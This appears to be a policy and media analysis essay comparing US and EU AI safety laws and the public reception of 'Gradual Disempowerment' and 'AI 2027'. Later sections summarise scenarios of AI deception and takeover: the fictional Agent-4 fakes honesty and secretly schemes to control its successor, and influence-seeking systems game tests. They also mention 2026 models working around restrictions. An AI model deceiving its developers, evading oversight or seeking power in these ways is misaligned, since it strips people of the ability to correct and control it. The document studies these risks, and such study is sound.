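New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, it defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, including the 50-person threshold, the single-incident requirement and the test of whether the AI's conduct would be a crime if a human did it. It is stricter in other ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and a repeated violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for any violation. Large developers must also register with a new state office and pay its running costs.

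California and New York share a definition, but they didn't arrive at it separately, so it isn't two independent pieces of evidence about how legislators think. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text. The definition seems to have spread mainly because California had already enacted it, which is closer to a context bias than to the appeal of a good story.

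Both laws are also exceptions. Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Hatz and colleagues count 191 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2023, of which 14 became law, on subjects that included elections, privacy and pornography. Legislators have spent much of their time on everyday harms, though someone who reads only SB 53 might conclude that they ignore them. It is unclear whether the laws on those harms will survive.

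### What happened to the laws on diffuse harm

In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when automated decisions unlawfully disadvantage people because of a trait such as race or age. The law required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the companies that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent it. An employer could break the law through carelessness, even if nobody had meant the software to be unfair.

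Colorado's AI law never took effect. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged it in court, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on equal protection grounds (Alston & Bird, 2026). The state agreed to delay enforcement. In May the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops both the concept of algorithmic discrimination and the duty to avoid it. Companies also no longer need a programme for managing that risk, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group critical of the change.

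Companies must still keep records and tell people about automated tools that materially influence important decisions about them. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law is due to take effect on the same day as New York's, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

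The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, is broader. Its high-risk rules cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing. Providers must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which also worried the nuclear specialists. The act exempts military systems, however. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

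By the start of 2027, California and New York will both have rules in force for escaped machines and AI-assisted weapons, while Colorado has weakened its rules on biased software and the Commission has sought to delay Europe's. This looks like the skew we would expect if the claim were true, but cost explains much of it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require documents, and their heaviest duties fall on the few developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's original law and the European rules affect large numbers of employers, banks and landlords, so many more businesses have a reason to object. Critics in Colorado complained that the law would stifle innovation, an objection that would apply equally to a law about dangers involving a villain if compliance cost as much.

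### Does the law need a culprit?

Lawyers might offer a simpler reason for listing acts and incidents. To enforce a law, the state needs somebody it can hold responsible and something it can prove. An attorney general can sue a company whose model helped build a weapon, but can't sue competition between banks or prove when a ministry lost control of its budget. On this explanation, SB 53 would look much the same even if legislators had never encountered fictional AIs like Skynet.

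Some evidence suggests that state laws favour rules that outsiders can check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review which companies and models the law covers, and to favour definitions that outsiders can verify. Colorado dropped the duty to take reasonable care, which is harder to judge, and kept duties an inspector can easily check, such as giving notice and keeping records.

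Europe's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models followed a similar pattern. The act defines the "systemic risk" of these models broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, even if no single incident causes it. But the code of practice that companies can follow to comply, published in 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Companies must look for other risks too, but once the drafters had to tell companies what to do, they produced a list much like California's.

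However, that explanation doesn't account for why SB 53 is so narrow, because the state doesn't have to prove a catastrophe to enforce it. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish its plan, breaking it, hiding an incident or making misleading statements. The state can prove any of these whether the plan covers biological weapons or customers who can no longer reach a human being. The legislature could have required a published assessment of slow harms and had it enforced the same way.

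Listing harmful acts also leaves open who is responsible for them. The RAISE Act expressly lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may have caused a catastrophe. Even when a model helps a terrorist make a weapon, the developer can blame the terrorist, the terrorist's supplier or a customer who removed the model's safeguards.

A law needs someone to carry out its duties, but that person need not be the villain of the story. Governments could carry out the Montreal Protocol without showing that a particular person's spray can had caused a particular case of skin cancer. The need for enforceable rules therefore helps explain why these laws set thresholds, use precise wording and impose duties on companies. It explains less well why the legislature chose weapons, crimes and escapes as the acts that count. Expert opinion may have influenced that choice more, since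 weapons and cyberattacks also came first when AI experts chose the risks that most concerned them.

Drafting records could help separate these explanations. If early versions of SB 53 included slow harms and lawyers removed them as unprovable, that would support the enforceability explanation. If nobody suggested them, the more likely cause would be a lack of attention, whether or not stories caused it. A workable duty is fairly easy to imagine, at least for the early steps. For example, a legislature could require banks to report how often their staff overrule the lending software, and to show once a year that they can approve loans for a week without it.

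## A threat model without a villain: gradual disempowerment beside AI 2027

In early 2025, two groups of researchers described how humanity might permanently lose control of its future to AI. In January, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about dangers like the one in the story of the bank. In April, a team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story in which an AI system deceives the company that made it. Both groups think humanity could die out as a result. Because the two accounts appeared three months apart and could end equally badly, comparing how widely they spread is a rough test of whether having a villain helps an account reach more people.

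### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Another is that these systems can't run without people, who do the work, pay the taxes and pass on the ideas. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI could remove it by doing the work instead.

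In the United States, household spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and less of the money goes to workers.

Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60 to 6 percent. Workers earn as much in total as before, but their spending has far less influence on what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. The warning signs might come late, because in one projection in the paper, wages rise for a while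 and then collapse before machines can do every job. People would then be doing well during the period when they could still resist.

Governments could change in a similar way. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits might become less accountable too. If machines replace soldiers and police officers, nobody would be left who could refuse an order to put down a protest. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them, but that limit disappears if AI systems write, select and increasingly read most of what circulates.

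These systems may not correct each other. If voters made the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their money, but the government would no longer depend on taxing them. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax. People could lose power this way even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none planned to take over.

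Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an earlier version of this idea in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). He pointed out that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it, and training an AI system only to lower the number would reward either method. Companies that pursue profits and politicians who pursue approval would have the same problem. Christiano expected people to get richer for a time, and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

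The second half of his post describes a threat closer to a villain. Training also produces AI systems that seek influence, make themselves useful while they are weak, and turn on people during a crisis. Christiano called the first outcome "going out with a whimper" and the second "going out with a bang". He thought both were more realistic than a single malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise.

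### A story with dates

*AI 2027* proceeds month by month. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its AI research and stay ahead of its American rivals and a Chinese company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The training process could check honesty only in a narrow range of tasks, and Agent-4 has learned to seem honest without being honest. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

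Researchers find signs of this, and somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, and in 2030 an AI system releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone. In the other ending the company slows down and humans stay in control.

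Agent-4, the villain of AI 2027, could not succeed without the race, which is a structural danger. OpenBrain's leaders override the safety team because they fear falling behind, and American officials share that fear. Without a rival, the committee could shelve Agent-4 for a year and lose little.

The path to the deadly ending of *AI 2027* also looks much like gradual disempowerment for a while. Officials take the AI's advice because it is better than anyone else's. Managers go through the motions of managing, most people live comfortably on a state income, and governments let robot factories spread because so much money is at stake. In the scenario, a hidden plan lies behind these events, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives could be enough to produce them.

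### How far each account travelled

*AI 2027* got attention at once. The Star's newspaper column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) introduced it to readers the week it was released. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, reported almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks and 166,000 views of one interview. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on podcasts, including one from the New York Times and one by the conservative host Glenn Beck.

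In May 2025 Kokotajlo gave a long interview to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), published as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Rodriguez and Cox said in a 2026 podcast introduction that millions of people had read it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* found its first audience among researchers. A version appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. That August, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) used the scenario to illustrate one of its risk types, gradual loss of control. A year later, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticised it as a leading example of a new class of scenarios. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, also explained the argument in the Guardian in May 2025, but 17 months later a CBS News headline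 still presented the idea as unknown: *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

| Measure | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Audience in the first weeks | No count available | Almost a million website visitors |
| National press | Guardian essay after four months, CBS News after 21 | Newspaper column in the first week, New York Times interview in the second month |
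| Named readers in government | None known | The US vice president |
| Congress | No mention in one search of its records | Lead author testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 |
| Academic citations | No count available | No count available |

*AI 2027* clearly did better with the public and politicians, but the comparison is uneven. The visitor count comes from the team itself, and some of those visitors probably left after a few paragraphs. Officials may have read *Gradual Disempowerment* without saying so, and a search for the phrase would miss a hearing where somebody described the idea in other words. The idea also worries some specialists. Many of the American security experts surveyed in 2026 picked it from a list of threats.

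### What carried *AI 2027* further

Much of the difference may come from the people behind the scenario. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, which The Star's column mentioned early on. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a well-known forecasting leaderboard, and the popular blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Alexander also presented the team's credentials in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, and the team planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for rival ones. Kulveit's group included established academics, but their paper has headings like "Anticipatory Disinvestment", and most people would find *AI 2027* easier to finish even if nobody in it were plotting anything.

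Two of Kokotajlo's other scenarios could help separate these influences. In August 2021 he published a less elaborate, year-by-year scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. There is no sign that it then reached an audience comparable to AI 2027's, so dates and good forecasting were evidently not enough to attract one.

The other is *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 under a deal between the United States and China. It comes from much the same team and is also a detailed scenario, but its plot centres on cooperation instead of betrayal. If it attracted as many readers as *AI 2027*, that would suggest the villain mattered less to the earlier scenario's popularity than the team did, but no audience figures are available.

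Dates probably still helped *AI 2027*. A journalist can return to a dated forecast every few months to check its accuracy, and a politician can work out whether the danger falls within the current term of office. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities in detail is valuable.

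Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable but can make it feel more so. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The theft, leak and committee vote in *AI 2027* could lead readers to make the same mistake, whether or not they care about the deceitful machine.

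Forecasters who give precise dates also risk embarrassment. The team has since explained in added notes that 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but that its median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 it moved its median a year and a half later for one milestone, an AI system that codes better and faster than the best engineers.

The two accounts also differ in how easily a reader can think of a remedy. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said that neither ending was a recommendation, but the committee scene makes one option obvious: stop using Agent-4. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing the revenue it generates and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies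 would gain by getting around them and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind. Governments acted on the ozone layer without a villain, but they had a fairly cheap remedy, whereas a politician persuaded by *Gradual Disempowerment* has no comparable treaty to propose.

Douthat's interview suggests that the villain mattered too. He began by asking how fast the AI revolution was happening and soon asked when Skynet would be fully operational. Vance seems to have been at least as interested in a human rival, since he worried that pausing AI development could leave the United States behind China. Some readers concluded from this that the scenario had failed as a warning, while others were impressed that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

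There is little evidence that *AI 2027* drew attention away from gradual disempowerment. AI researchers rarely named gradual disempowerment as their main worry even in 2024, before either account existed. CBS News's headline makes most sense to readers who have already heard of some other AI doom scenario. Interest in rogue machines may have helped gradual disempowerment reach the national news. In one experiment, extinction headlines similarly made people take AI's present harms slightly more seriously.

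### Scheming machines or failing institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* may also have spread less because people find it less convincing. Researchers disagree about which danger is more likely, and some critics think writing about AI catastrophe has long focused more on human-like machines than on institutions and corporate power.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made this criticism in *AI going rogue?* after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with humans or by supposing that it would become conscious. One assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered the infrastructure AI depends on, the power of large technology companies, or politics. Bareis and his colleagues want researchers to spend less effort imagining the worst possible outcome and more studying how societies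 are building and using AI now.

Their method partly explains this result. They searched two academic databases for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". One of the search phrases was "rogue AI", so the search was likely to find papers about rogue machines. They ran it in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. They also left out work that wasn't peer-reviewed, such as Christiano's post, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. So the review is good evidence about one body of academic writing, but it can't show what the field as a whole neglects.

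Its objection to conscious machines also doesn't answer the better arguments for expecting a goal-directed AI. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because that is how it gets more responsibility. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its designers intended. Testing may not help much, since such a system will also try to pass the tests. Christiano also saw a reason for hope, because developers improve systems gradually and might give a system the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, but said he didn't know how often.

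The incidents of 2026, in which models worked around restrictions on their own, make this danger easier to take seriously. They don't show that any model has a lasting plan like Agent-4's.

Gradual disempowerment needs no such plan, but it faces other objections. If AI systems are honest and do what people ask, citizens could ask them whether people are losing influence and how to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that knowing about the problem isn't enough, because competitors will displace anyone who refuses to hand over decisions. Another objection is that people who own shares in AI companies would keep their power. Their paper cites the researcher Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

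*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual accounts all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That isn't obvious, because a society whose courts, schools and markets are breaking down might also have trouble building data centres, which would slow the process.

Someone could accept all of these arguments and worry about both dangers. Christiano did, and thought they would interact. A government that has come to rely on AI systems it doesn't understand would struggle to notice if one was scheming.

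### How structural dangers acquire a culprit

Journalists sometimes add a villain when they retell a structural account. Landymore (2026) reported on gradual disempowerment for the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. The article's summary accurately says that people are ceding more of their thinking and decisions to AI. The headline turns this into control by AI, although the main point of the gradual disempowerment paper is that people can lose control without any human or machine seizing it.

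Accounts of the AI race often give it a human culprit. According to International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026), researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence without adequately addressing the risks. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) named the same two companies, whereas *AI 2027* had used an invented one to avoid singling anybody out.

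This may be a fairly recent change. In their 2024 essay *American Paranoia*, Choi and Babcock found that when articles about AI blamed people, they blamed bad individuals and foreign states, not AI companies. Their evidence is weak, because they relied partly on ChatGPT to interpret a selection of articles from Fox News and the New York Times. But blaming the companies would fit the public mood of 2026, when polls found widespread distrust of AI company leaders.

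Naming companies can be accurate, since people at those companies do choose to race. But by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, blaming OpenAI alone would be misleading, because Anthropic and others could keep racing if it stopped. Blaming several leading companies together is more reasonable, because they could agree to slow down.

Adding a human villain to the story can also change which danger it describes. The AI Futures Project's 2025 post "How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world" describes an agentive threat, in which a person uses AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their concern from the concentration of power in a small group of people. In their account, even the powerful may end up handing control to AI systems, and removing an ambitious chief executive would not prevent that.

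Retelling doesn't always add a villain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and without a single responsible agent, just as the original paper does. But its flowchart follows only the economic part of the argument, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live, and leaves out the parts about culture and the state. So retelling can also simplify a structural account into a familiar fear about unemployment. Messages about that fear did very well when the Seismic Foundation tested them on Americans.

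These examples show that structural accounts can acquire villains, but they don't show that villains help the accounts spread. CBS News's headline about gradual disempowerment had no villain and Landymore's did, but no readership figures are available for either. News sites often test two headlines on the same article and keep the one that gets more clicks, so some editors may already have better evidence on this than researchers do.

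A danger is easier for politicians to handle when it has a culprit. Senators can question the heads of two companies about a race. In the same testimony, Kokotajlo described a future in which humans resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AI systems and depend on those systems to explain what is happening. Questioning the chief executives might slow the arrival of such systems, but it wouldn't stop a bank or a ministry from relying on the AI systems it already has.
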